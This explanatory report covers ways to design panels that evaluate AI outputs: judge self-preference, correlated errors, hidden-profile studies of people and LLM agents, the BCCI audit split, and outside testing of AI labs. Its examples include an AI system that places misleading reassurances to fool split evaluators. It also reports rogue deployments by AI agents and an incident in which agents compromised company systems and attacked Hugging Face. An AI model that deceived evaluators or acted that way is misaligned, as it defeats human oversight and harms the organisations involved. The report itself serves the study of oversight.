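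Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by having different judges evaluate the same responses. Comparing one judge's support for different families would not isolate this preference. Qwen's responses, for example, were the best on average, so even a fair judge would prefer them. They received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. All four judges favored their own family, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce this preference.

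Familiarity may explain much of the preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, word for word, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though this association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. The effect was large enough that panels in which one judge shared a family with one competitor reached a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families 18.5% of the time.

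Dividing a response probably leaves this preference in place, because every part keeps its author's style. If the hospital's evaluators come from the same model family as the system that wrote the treatment plan, each may judge the few pages it reads slightly too generously. It is unclear how much this affects a pass-or-fail verdict, since Awuni and colleagues studied only comparisons between two responses.

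### What changes when the views differ

Every judge in these panels saw the whole item, so the results do not show how the correlation changes when evaluators see different parts. It could fall, because fewer evaluators would read any given misleading sentence. It could also rise if the division removes evidence that evaluators need.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, give a reason to expect the second effect. They had three small models judge whether claims were true, with and without a trusted reference text. When the false claims contained altered numbers or names, the correlation between the models' misses was about 0.39 without the reference and zero with it. The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the models made hardly any errors when they had the reference. Of 190 false scientific claims, there were ten that all three models accepted without a reference and none that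 all three accepted with one. The correlation on those 190 claims was still 0.25 when the reference was a few key sentences and 0.11 when it was a full abstract.

Without a reference, the models had to rely on what they already knew, which was probably similar across models. Similarly, an evaluator that receives the tramadol dose without the patient's kidney function can only compare the dose with the usual one. Another model would probably make the same comparison and reach the same wrong verdict.

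Evaluators may need only a small part of the evidence they lack. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one benchmark, the best judge without the source text had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst judge with the source had 0.775. Showing the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. In the tramadol example, the kidney result might be enough.

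When each part of a response goes to a different evaluator, a weakness that all the evaluators share makes them miss the same kind of fault throughout the response. Suppose a system makes the same type of dosing mistake in four parts of a plan, and each evaluator misses 20% of such mistakes. If the misses are independent, all four mistakes get through in only 0.16% of plans. If the evaluators are copies of one model that cannot detect a fifth of all types of dosing mistake, all four get through in 20% of plans. The average is 0.8 missed mistakes per plan either way, but with the copies they are concentrated in plans where no evaluator finds a mistake.

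When evaluators see separate parts of a response, the organiser cannot use agreement between them to notice an error they share, but planting the same type of mistake in several parts would reveal it.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

An experiment could measure shared material and shared weaknesses separately. It would start with treatment plans that each contain one fault, and give two evaluators everything needed to find it, such as the dose and the kidney result. Half of the cases would also include a misleading sentence beside these facts.

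In one arrangement, a single coin toss decides for both evaluators, so either both see the sentence or neither does. In the other, a separate toss decides for each. The arrangements differ only in how often both evaluators see the sentence together. Each evaluator still sees it half the time, so their individual error rates should stay the same.

Suppose evaluators miss 10% of faults without the sentence and 40% with it, and have no weaknesses in common. Each misses 25% overall. With separate tosses, both miss the fault in 6.25% of plans, and the correlation is zero. With a single toss, both miss it in

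$$\tfrac12(0.40^2) + \tfrac12(0.10^2) = 8.5\%$$

of plans, which gives a correlation of 0.12. With 1,000 plans in each arrangement, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference should be visible.

Any correlation that remained with separate tosses would come from shared weaknesses or from faults that are hard for everyone. To tell these apart, the researchers could repeat the experiment with two sessions of one model, two models from different companies, and a model paired with a pharmacist. If the correlation were high for the two sessions and low for the model and the pharmacist, the model's own weaknesses would be the likely cause. If it were about the same for every pair, the difficulty of the faults would be a better explanation. The experiment should also include sound plans, to identify evaluators who miss no faults only because they reject everything.

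### Mixing people, programs and models

Measured behaviour seems to be a better guide than brand names for choosing models that differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used answers to chat prompts to estimate how differently 38 models write. Models whose writing differed more chose the same wrong answers less often on ten sets of benchmarks, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen for their differences in writing also agreed on wrong answers less often than random groups of similar ability.

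A program can differ from a model much more than another model does. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether pieces of code were correct, then replaced one randomly chosen model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. The number of effective votes hardly changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. All the gain came from cases where the panel had split four to three, since changing one vote can't overturn a larger majority.

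The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, so giving them one vote in seven wasted most of their value. They had an advantage, because Shu defined correct code using the full set of tests, so a partial run could never reject correct code. Still, it seems better to let a program decide the questions it can settle than to let models outvote it. For the treatment plan, a program could add up the paracetamol and apply the tramadol rule to the recorded kidney function, and reassuring wording in the plan would not affect the result. The program could not judge whether the physiotherapy is sensible, and a mistake in its rules would affect every plan.

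Adding people could plausibly reduce shared errors, but this is less well tested. A pharmacist has learned from patients and colleagues as well as from text, so may notice faults that every model misses. Kohli leaves open whether panels of people and models would be more independent, and the simulated human panels cannot answer that question. People who consult a model while they work may also adopt its errors, as Recchia and colleagues' participants often did.

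Mixing kinds of evaluator helps only if different kinds look for the same fault. If a pharmacist reads parts 1 to 4 and a model reads parts 11 to 13, the panel is mixed, but whether it catches the tramadol fault still depends on the model's blind spots. If the thirteen-person block design is repeated, each pair of parts should therefore go to a different kind of evaluator in the second round.

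## What happens when evaluators pool what they saw by discussion

Discussion could help evaluators find faults that span several parts of a response, without anyone having to work out in advance which parts belong together. For example, an evaluator who has the tramadol prescription but not the blood tests could ask a colleague about the patient's kidneys. But psychologists have studied groups whose members hold different information for four decades, and have found that these groups often fail to mention the facts that matter.

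### Hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral, so A was the best choice for anyone who saw all the facts.

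In one version, every student read the complete profiles. In another, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two students in a group had the same two. Each student also read all four of B's good points but only one bad point. Every student therefore had reason to prefer B, although the group together had all the facts in A's favour. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. A third version also hid A's strengths but divided the students' initial support between B and C.

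The students read the descriptions, privately noted a preference, and handed the descriptions back. They wrote down what they remembered and then talked until they agreed on a candidate. The instructions included a warning that other members might have information they lacked.

Of the groups with complete profiles, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the groups with hidden profiles. Discussion strengthened the initial bias. In the version that favoured B, the share of students preferring B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. The seven groups with hidden profiles that chose A each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

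Stasser and Titus explain this by noting that a fact is more likely to come up when more students know it. Suppose each student who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four know comes up with probability $1-0.7^4 \approx 0.76$, but a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.30. People also tend to mention facts that support their current preference. The students had to rely on memory, which probably made the problem worse, whereas evaluators could keep their pages in front of them.

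Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the meta-analysis. Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of its members' unique information a group pooled, but only at 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on unique information. Getting each separate fact mentioned therefore seems more important than dwelling on it, although groups that pool more may also be better in other ways.

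People can miss the best option even when they have all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information and then a written discussion that contained all the facts. The participants still hardly ever found the best option. A first impression seems to affect how people weigh the facts they learn later.

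Knowing other people's opinions can make people less likely to reach the right answer. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they did not know the other members' preferences, but only 28% did when they knew them. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts first and 7% if they exchanged preferences first. Evaluators should therefore tell each other what they saw before they share their verdicts.

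Some instructions help groups pool what they know. In a murder mystery in *Discovery of hidden profiles by decision making groups*, 67% of groups found the culprit when they believed the clues were sufficient to identify one, compared with 35% when they believed the clues were insufficient. An organiser could similarly tell a panel that the parts its members saw are together enough to settle whether a plan is sound. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their decision had turned out badly and explain why, which improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. Financial incentives seem less effective. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with shared goals and financial incentives still chose the inferior option most of the time.

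### Groups of AI agents

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for AI models, for their paper *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it when given all the information and usually failed otherwise.

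In one task, four agents choose between shelter in North Hill, East Town and West City. All four know seven facts, including that West City has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is the right answer. Neither the river level nor the dam rules out the bridge as clearly as the two facts together, which makes them similar to the kidney result and the tramadol dose.

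Across 15 models, groups with divided information were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single models with all the information were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in a group, at 67.1%, but scored about 98% with all the information. These models date from 2025, but Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Consilience* that the gap persists in the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 43% on the same tasks after ordinary discussion and 95% with all the information.

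Li and colleagues also gave the three tasks they had written to groups of people.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

People gained more from talking, even though they did worse than GPT-4.1 with complete information. Three tasks are too few to show that people are better at this in general.

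Larger groups of agents generally gained less from discussion. It raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points with three agents, 6.4 with five, 19.7 with six and 0.6 with seven. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since each group size had its own, and each size above four had only five. Longer discussion didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1 reached 23.3% accuracy after 15 rounds but fell to 13.3% after 20.

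### The agents did not ask

To find out why groups failed, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in the first round. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 24.1%, because a summary cannot include facts that nobody has mentioned.

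Li and colleagues conclude that agents do not consider what others might know but have not said. Weaker models quickly agreed on the option favoured by the facts they all had, while better ones noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more. The agents were not told that their information differed, whereas evaluators on a split panel would normally know this. Telling GPT-4.1 this raised its accuracy on the three original tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%. Asking it to share everything raised its accuracy to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% it achieved with complete information.

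Telling one of four agents to argue against the others raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 agents but lowered it from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash agents.

A short structured procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

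| Model | Ordinary discussion | Structured procedure |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

These are large gains, but the tasks contain few facts. Four agents who each share up to two facts in each of two rounds can mention 16 facts, and the shelter task has only 11. A treatment plan may contain hundreds, so its evaluators would have to choose much more carefully what to share.

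### Choosing who speaks and what to ask for

In Babu and colleagues' system, Consilience, a controller directs the discussion but does not answer the question itself. Before each message, every agent gives a probability for each possible answer. The controller uses these probabilities and the discussion so far to measure how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message repeated old facts or added new evidence, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group has grown confident too early. It then makes one of four requests:

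- *Challenge*: look for evidence against the leading answer.
- *Clarify*: explain why you disagree with the group.
- *Seek evidence*: give one relevant fact that nobody has mentioned, and explain which answers it supports or rules out.
- *Route*: give a few facts that distinguish the answers, if you have said little so far.

Requests to challenge or clarify go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. The other two types of request go to the agent who has spoken least and so probably has the most left to share. The simplest controller uses fixed rules to choose between requests, such as asking for a challenge when confidence is high but recent evidence is weak. Other versions use a small neural network or a language model.

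Consilience also comes with a statistical guarantee. Let $J$ be a score that combines the controller's measures, with lower values meaning a healthier discussion. At each round, the system tries out every available request from the same point and calculates the *regret* of the one the controller proposed:

$$R(a) = J(\text{after } a) - \min_{a'} J(\text{after } a').$$

A regret of zero means that no other request would have led to a better score. Babu and colleagues record the regrets at that round in $n$ earlier discussions and set a threshold at the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 earlier discussions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest regret. If the new discussion comes from the same process as the earlier ones, the regret of the controller's proposal has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. When the regret is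 above the threshold, the system makes the best available request instead.

The guarantee covers one round at a time, so over five rounds the chance that at least one proposal exceeds its threshold could be as high as 50%. Replacing a proposal may also change the later discussion enough that it no longer resembles earlier discussions. Most importantly, $J$ measures the state of the discussion, not whether the answer is right, and a controller that often chooses badly will have a high threshold.

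Consilience nevertheless performed well on HiddenBench. The controller with fixed rules averaged 0.83 accuracy across 12 models, compared with 0.26 when agents took turns. Little of this gain came from the guarantee, since the same controller averaged about 0.82 on those models without it. Removing the route request caused the largest loss of accuracy, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents fail to draw out what others know.

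On 11 of the 12 models, groups under the best controller matched or beat agents who had all the information. The fully informed agents did not discuss the task, so they had less opportunity to correct themselves. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 37% with all the information and 73% in a group under the fixed rules. This might mean that small models handle facts better a few at a time, or just that several rounds of work are better than one. Letting fully informed agents discuss the task under the same controller would help separate these explanations.

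### From choosing an answer to finding a fault

HiddenBench and Consilience test decisions between a few options, not evaluations of AI responses. In HiddenBench, the facts that everyone knows always favour a wrong answer, so asking for reasons to doubt the leading option pushes the group in the right direction. But the leading opinion about a treatment plan will usually be that it is sound, and will usually be correct. At the 3% fault rate assumed earlier, if asking for objections led a panel to reject 5% of sound plans, the panel would wrongly reject more plans than there are faulty ones.

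A more basic difference is that nobody in these tasks passes on a misleading passage. Each message shows an evaluator more of the whole, so sharing everything gives each of them a nearly full view. The agents in HiddenBench did best when they shared everything, and every agent in Consilience reads every message. If the evaluators of a treatment plan did the same, the one evaluating the tramadol would see the reassuring sentence in part 1 that the split had kept from them.

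The sentence might even become more convincing when a colleague who believed it repeats it, whether in discussion or in a written summary. In the plan it is a claim by the AI system, but coming from a colleague it may sound like something a second person has checked. You et al. identify another danger in panels of AI judges that revise their views after reading one another's reasons: agreement can suppress useful evidence held by a minority.

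### What to let evaluators exchange

An organiser can limit the exchange between evaluators instead of allowing free discussion or none. The table compares four ways to do this, using the tramadol mistake and the excess paracetamol, which only someone who knows the doses in parts 6, 9 and 13 can detect. It assumes that the four evaluators have parts 1 to 4, 5 to 7, 8 to 10, and 11 to 13 respectively.

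| What evaluators may send | Tramadol mistake | Excess paracetamol | What else the message can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Not found | Not found | Pressure to agree |
| Verdicts with reasons | Found if the reasons mention the clearance and the dose | Found if all three reasons mention the amounts | Any claim the evaluator believed |
| Answers to fixed questions | Found if the organiser asked for both figures | Found if the organiser asked for the amount of each drug | False figures, but no arguments |
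| One named part, on request | Found if the right evaluator asks for the right part | Not found, since one more part brings the total only to 3 grams | Everything in that part |

Verdicts are the safest thing to send, but they can hide what the evaluators collectively know. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people judging a suspect. All of them know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each has two facts for guilt and one for innocence, so each votes guilty, although together they have three facts for innocence and two for guilt. If evaluators may send only verdicts, they should send them to the integrator and not to each other, because knowing other people's preferences made hidden profiles harder to solve.

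Giving reasons can reveal more, but evaluators usually explain what stood out to them, and an ordinary dose doesn't stand out. Reasons can also make one claim look like several. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* connects failures to solve hidden profiles with people's failure to take repetition into account. If an AI system puts the same reassurance in four parts, four evaluators may report it, and an integrator could mistake their reports for independent confirmation.

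An evaluator answering a fixed question such as "What is the creatinine clearance, in mL/min?" can give a number but not an argument. But if the question were "Does the plan adjust doses for kidney function?", the evaluator with part 1 could pass on the misleading claim by answering "yes". Fixed questions should therefore be about figures and events rather than conclusions.

By requesting a part by name, evaluators can uncover dependencies that the organiser did not anticipate. They need a list of the parts to choose from, and the organiser should write its titles. If the AI system wrote them, it could call part 4 "Blood tests (all doses adjusted)" and mislead everyone who read the list.

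### One exchange on the treatment plan

Suppose the four evaluators have read their parts of the treatment plan, and each privately judges that it passes. The organiser keeps these verdicts sealed, shows everyone the thirteen neutral titles, and asks each evaluator which other part would most likely change their mind.

The fourth evaluator has the tramadol prescription and knows that the right dose can depend on kidney function, so they ask for part 4, "Blood tests". The organiser sends only that part. It shows a clearance low enough to require a reduced dose under the prescribing rule. The evaluator changes the verdict to a fail, citing the two parts and the rule. A second reader then receives parts 4 and 11 to check the objection.

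The fourth evaluator has read parts 4, 11, 12 and 13, but still not the summary in part 1. In an open discussion, this evaluator might have asked, "Has anyone checked her kidneys?" The first evaluator, who has both the summary and the blood tests, might have replied that all doses take account of kidney function. That would have seemed to answer the question, and the plan might have passed.

The exchange depends on the evaluator asking the right question, which the agents in HiddenBench did badly, so the organiser should require evaluators to make a request instead of just allowing it. Even then, if evaluators ask for the right part 60% of the time and notice the contradiction 80% of the time once they have both parts, they will find only 48% of such faults. The thirteen-person block design would find 80%, because it does not rely on anyone to ask.

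Requests require much less reading, however. If each of the four evaluators requests one extra part, the panel reads 17 parts, or about 1.3 times the length of the plan, compared with four times for the block design. The original division gives both parts of a pair to the same evaluator for 15 of the 78 pairs, and four requests can add at most 13 more, so requests are worthwhile only if the evaluators know which pairs matter.

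The system could also put its reassurance next to the blood tests. If part 4 said "clearance 24 mL/min, doses adjusted accordingly", a request for that part would return the misleading claim too, whereas a fixed question would return only the number 24. It therefore seems best to use fixed questions for known dependencies, such as the one between drugs and kidney function, and requests for everything else.

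Researchers could test these rules by adapting HiddenBench's tasks into responses with and without a fault that spans several parts, and adding a false reassurance to one agent's information in half of them. If evaluators found the most faults under full disclosure when there was no reassurance, but found more with fixed questions when there was one, the extra exposure under full disclosure would be causing harm. If they found the most faults under full disclosure in both cases, without raising more false alarms, there would be little reason to restrict what evaluators tell one another.

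## Splitting access between auditing organisations

In the panels described so far, an organiser decides what each evaluator sees. When the evaluators are separate organisations, the company being audited often has a say in that decision and may have something to hide.

### A bank with two auditors

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was a $22 billion business when regulators closed it for fraud in July 1991. In the 1970s its founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, had divided it into two main banks under a holding company. The Luxembourg bank worked mostly in Europe and the Middle East, and the Grand Cayman bank mostly in poorer countries. Ernst & Whinney audited the holding company and the Luxembourg bank, Price Waterhouse audited the Grand Cayman bank, and neither accounting firm had the right to audit everything.

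Such a division makes it easy to hide a bad loan. Suppose a borrower can't repay $50 million to the Luxembourg bank. The Cayman bank lends $50 million to a company that the borrower secretly owns, and the borrower uses the money to pay off the first loan. The Luxembourg bank's auditor sees a repaid loan, and the Cayman bank's auditor sees a new loan with no missed payments. Only someone with both sets of books can see that the debt has moved from one bank to the other. This is a cross-part fault like the tramadol mistake, but somebody created it on purpose. In 1990 Price Waterhouse found that BCCI had done something similar, with new loans in Bahrain going partly to repay overdue loans elsewhere.

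A US Senate subcommittee that investigated BCCI concluded in 1992 that dividing the audit was "a significant mechanism" for hiding fraud in the bank's early years. Neither auditor objected to the division for more than a decade. BCCI's chief financial officer, Masihur Rahman, testified that he had insisted on hiring two of the biggest firms because the bank's structure worried him. This gave little protection because, he explained, "you could get half a picture" unless you knew the position of both companies.

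The arrangement broke down after the bank's treasury, which belonged to the Cayman side, reported losses of about $500 million in 1985, as much as the bank's entire capital. BCCI blamed unauthorised trading by a junior officer, who later told associates that the losses came from years of false bookkeeping. Ernst & Whinney said it first heard of the problem in February 1986. It demanded responsibility for the whole audit, then resigned, and from 1987 Price Waterhouse audited the consolidated accounts alone.

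### Why one auditor for everything was not enough

The division does not fully explain why the fraud took so long to come out, because Price Waterhouse continued to certify the accounts until 1990, even after the division had ended. For 1987 it recorded concerns about accounts with close to $1 billion in loans. One shipping group owed $318 million, equal to 23% of the bank's capital, and the auditors considered the financial information behind those loans inadequate. They asked for improvements, which BCCI promised but did not make. In April 1990 the firm told the Bank of England that some transactions were "false and deceitful". It still certified the 1989 accounts that month, after the government of Abu Dhabi promised to cover the losses.

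One explanation is that Price Waterhouse had enough evidence and did not act on it. The subcommittee noted that BCCI paid its auditors about $5 million a year and had lent money to Price Waterhouse partnerships in Barbados and Panama. Another is that the firm still had not seen all the records. Swaleh Naqvi, who had run the bank under Abedi, kept about 6,000 files that the auditors discovered only in November 1990. A Kuwaiti affiliate refused to show its records, and Swiss secrecy law protected other records. Price Waterhouse said that managers, shareholders and borrowers had worked together to deceive it with false documents.

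Both explanations are probably partly right, but the subcommittee could not establish how much weight each deserves. Price Waterhouse's British partnership refused to hand over its audit reports, saying that British law prevented it. The subcommittee had no reports for some years and only fragments for others.

A British disciplinary body later fined the firm £150,000, with £825,000 in costs. According to Accountancy Age's *BCCI*, the body found that the audits for 1987 to 1989 had failed to properly disclose BCCI's relationship with ICIC, a Cayman group that the bank effectively controlled, but did not question the audit staff's honesty. The firm's chairman replied that BCCI had deceived it. Accountancy Age reports that he quoted Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official British inquiry, as doubting that other auditors "would have acted very differently". ICIC was formally a separate business,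 so an auditor who saw all of BCCI's own books but no others would have missed part of the fraud.

Price Waterhouse's national partnerships were legally separate firms, and they also had only partial views of BCCI. In February 1989 the American partnership proposed a worldwide review of how BCCI dealt with its regulators. By March, BCCI and its lawyer had narrowed the job to preventing money laundering at the parts of the bank implicated in a US undercover operation. The British partnership already knew that BCCI had lent heavily against shares in First American, a US bank that BCCI secretly and illegally controlled. The subcommittee found no evidence that the British partnership had told its American colleagues about BCCI's ownership of First American. It called the Americans' work professional and diligent, but unilluminating.

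### One auditor who answers for the others

Large companies still need many auditors, because a local firm knows a country's laws, language and business practices better than a distant one. The usual safeguard is to put one auditor in charge. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) sets the international rules for doing this, which apply to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2023.

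Under these rules a *group auditor* directs *component auditors*, who each examine part of the business. The group auditor, not the company, decides what counts as a component. Component auditors must report suspected fraud, signs of bias in management's figures, and any related parties the group auditor did not know about. The group auditor must tell them about related parties relevant to their work, and must check that the figures they examined are the ones that went into the consolidated accounts.

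The group auditor also has to guard against *aggregation risk*, the chance that small errors add up to a large one. Suppose an error of more than £10 million would matter to the whole group, and five component auditors each ignore anything below that amount. Each could overlook a £4 million error, for a total of £20 million. The excess paracetamol in the treatment plan is the same problem. To reduce this risk, the standard requires a lower limit for each component than for the group, but a lower limit would not expose a bad loan that had moved between banks. To find that, auditors have to compare the transactions or discover that the borrowers are connected.

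If management restricts access so severely that the group auditor cannot form an opinion, the auditor must refuse the job, withdraw, or publicly decline to give an opinion. The published report normally doesn't mention the component auditors, and even where the law requires it to, the group auditor remains fully responsible.

These rules would have prevented the arrangement BCCI had before 1987, in which no auditor had access to everything. They would have helped less afterwards, when Price Waterhouse was responsible for auditing all of BCCI and accepted its promises. The rule on restricted access might have forced an earlier confrontation over missing records, but only those the auditors knew existed.

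### Two auditors who share the work

In a *joint audit*, two firms plan the audit together, divide the work, review each other's share and sign one report. *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, from the International Federation of Accountants, estimates that joint audits take place in as many as 55 jurisdictions. France has required them for listed companies since 1966, partly to make it harder for managers to collude with an auditor.

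In a joint audit, two firms divide the work, but each must do enough to form an opinion on the accounts as a whole, according to *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* by H2A, the French audit regulator. Both firms study the company and its main risks. They then share out the detailed checks, and each must document its review of the other's work. The regulator also tries to stop one firm from doing nearly all the work. According to *Joint audit in France* (2022), published under the regulator's former name, H3C, a split of hours and fees within 60:40 counts as balanced unless there is evidence otherwise, while anything beyond 70:30 is presumed unbalanced.

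Denmark had no such minimum. Some firms became known as "lunch auditors" because they attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed a report on work that another firm had done. H2A notes that this was apparently not widespread, but it damaged the reputation of joint audits. Danish legislators abolished the joint audit requirement from 2005. That year 68% of listed companies chose a single auditor, and by 2019 98% did.

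Joint audits cost more, and most studies have not found that they improve quality. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a research review for the Dutch finance ministry, found two exceptions. One was a study of Sweden, where joint audits are voluntary, so better-run companies may be more likely to choose them. The other covered only 32 Egyptian companies. Denmark's abolition of its joint audit requirement allows a cleaner comparison, and a study of its listed companies from 2002 to 2010 found no link between joint audits and quality.

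However, those researchers left out financial companies and measured quality by *abnormal accruals*, which are adjustments to profit that a company's business does not seem to explain. This measure can show whether ordinary accounts are slightly more or less reliable, but it is little help in judging whether a second firm would expose a rare, deliberate fraud at a bank. The French regulator told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that France seems to have had relatively few accounting scandals, but the regulator had not tested whether joint audits were the reason.

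Newer evidence is more favourable. Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, compared a large sample of European companies and found that the higher fees in France coincided with lower audit risk. They also measured quality by how readily auditors warned that a company might not survive, and reached the same conclusion. They believe the extra fees pay for extra work. But France differs from its neighbours in other ways, so joint audits may not explain all of the difference.

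### Why a second auditor may add little

Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, argue that two firms may gather less evidence than one because each can rely on the other's work. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each unit of evidence reduces the expected cost of mistakes by $b$, and that a firm which has already gathered $q$ units pays $cq$ for the next one. A firm that bears a share $s$ of the cost of mistakes will stop when the next unit costs more than it saves the firm, which happens at

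$$q = \frac{sb}{c}.$$

If $b/c$ is 100 for a big firm, one working alone gathers 100 units of evidence. Two big firms that share the cost of mistakes equally gather 50 each, so the total is unchanged. If a big firm instead bears 60% of the cost and a small firm bears 40% and pays twice as much for each unit of evidence, they gather 60 and 20 units, for a total of 80. In Deng and colleagues' fuller model, two big firms also do as well as one, while a big firm paired with a small one does worse.

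People may also become less careful when they share responsibility. Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander (2019), in *Who's Watching?*, asked 47 senior auditors and partners whether a company was likely to stay in business. Some worked under joint-audit conditions, some expected an internal review, and others expected no review. Those in the joint audit were the least sceptical, possibly because they expected to share the blame for a mistake. The experiment was small and all the participants came from one of the four largest accounting firms, but evaluators of AI systems could also become less careful if they know that another organisation will check their work.

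Dividing the work evenly does not clearly solve this. Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß (2018), in *Joint Audits*, found that French audits with more balanced workloads had lower quality and higher fees. *Joint audit work allocation in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026), which covers 347 companies in France and Morocco, found no significant link between the division of work and audit quality in France. A minimum share can prevent one auditor from doing almost none of the work, but there is little reason to require an equal split.

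The academics whom Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted doubted that joint audits should be compulsory. They thought group audits and firms' own quality controls already provide most of the quality benefit.

### What outside testers of AI models have seen

The nearest equivalent of a group audit in AI is a pilot by METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could publish, and then combined its findings in a public report.

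METR had planned this approach in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which describes assessing each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. METR carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence by what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them (opportunity). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments very hard to shut down.

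Suppose three organisations each investigated a different aspect of the same AI agents' deployment. The first, testing capabilities, might find that the agents could copy themselves to another machine, but only if nobody was watching. The second might find that they sometimes disobeyed instructions, though usually harmlessly. The third might find machines that nobody monitored, which would matter little if the agents were obedient or incapable. Each organisation could reasonably call its finding a moderate concern, and nobody would learn that all three findings applied to the same agents on the same machines.

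METR saw much more than the public, but the companies still controlled what they disclosed. The companies could redact or anonymise confidential details, and withdraw without anyone announcing that they had taken part. METR acknowledges that it needed good relations with them and sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither well supported nor very relevant. It still had more independence than in some earlier work. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

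Readers of such a report see less than the evaluator who wrote it. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a member of its staff, said that the public version left out details of OpenAI's assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, but that none of this affected the conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw confidential material and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. Someone outside the company has therefore at least seen the passages that readers cannot check.

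Evaluators can also learn more by asking follow-up questions. In the same review, METR's questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A reviewer with a fixed set of documents would have been less likely to discover this, because the relevant knowledge was spread across different people.

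OpenAI set tighter limits when METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents compromised some of the company's own systems and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the investigators could examine activity only from 7 to 13 July and had a list of seven questions to answer. The commenters also say that the investigators could not query the model most involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, and that OpenAI originally allowed two days on its premises but invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. The commenters objected that the agents' activity had begun before 7 July and continued after 13 July.

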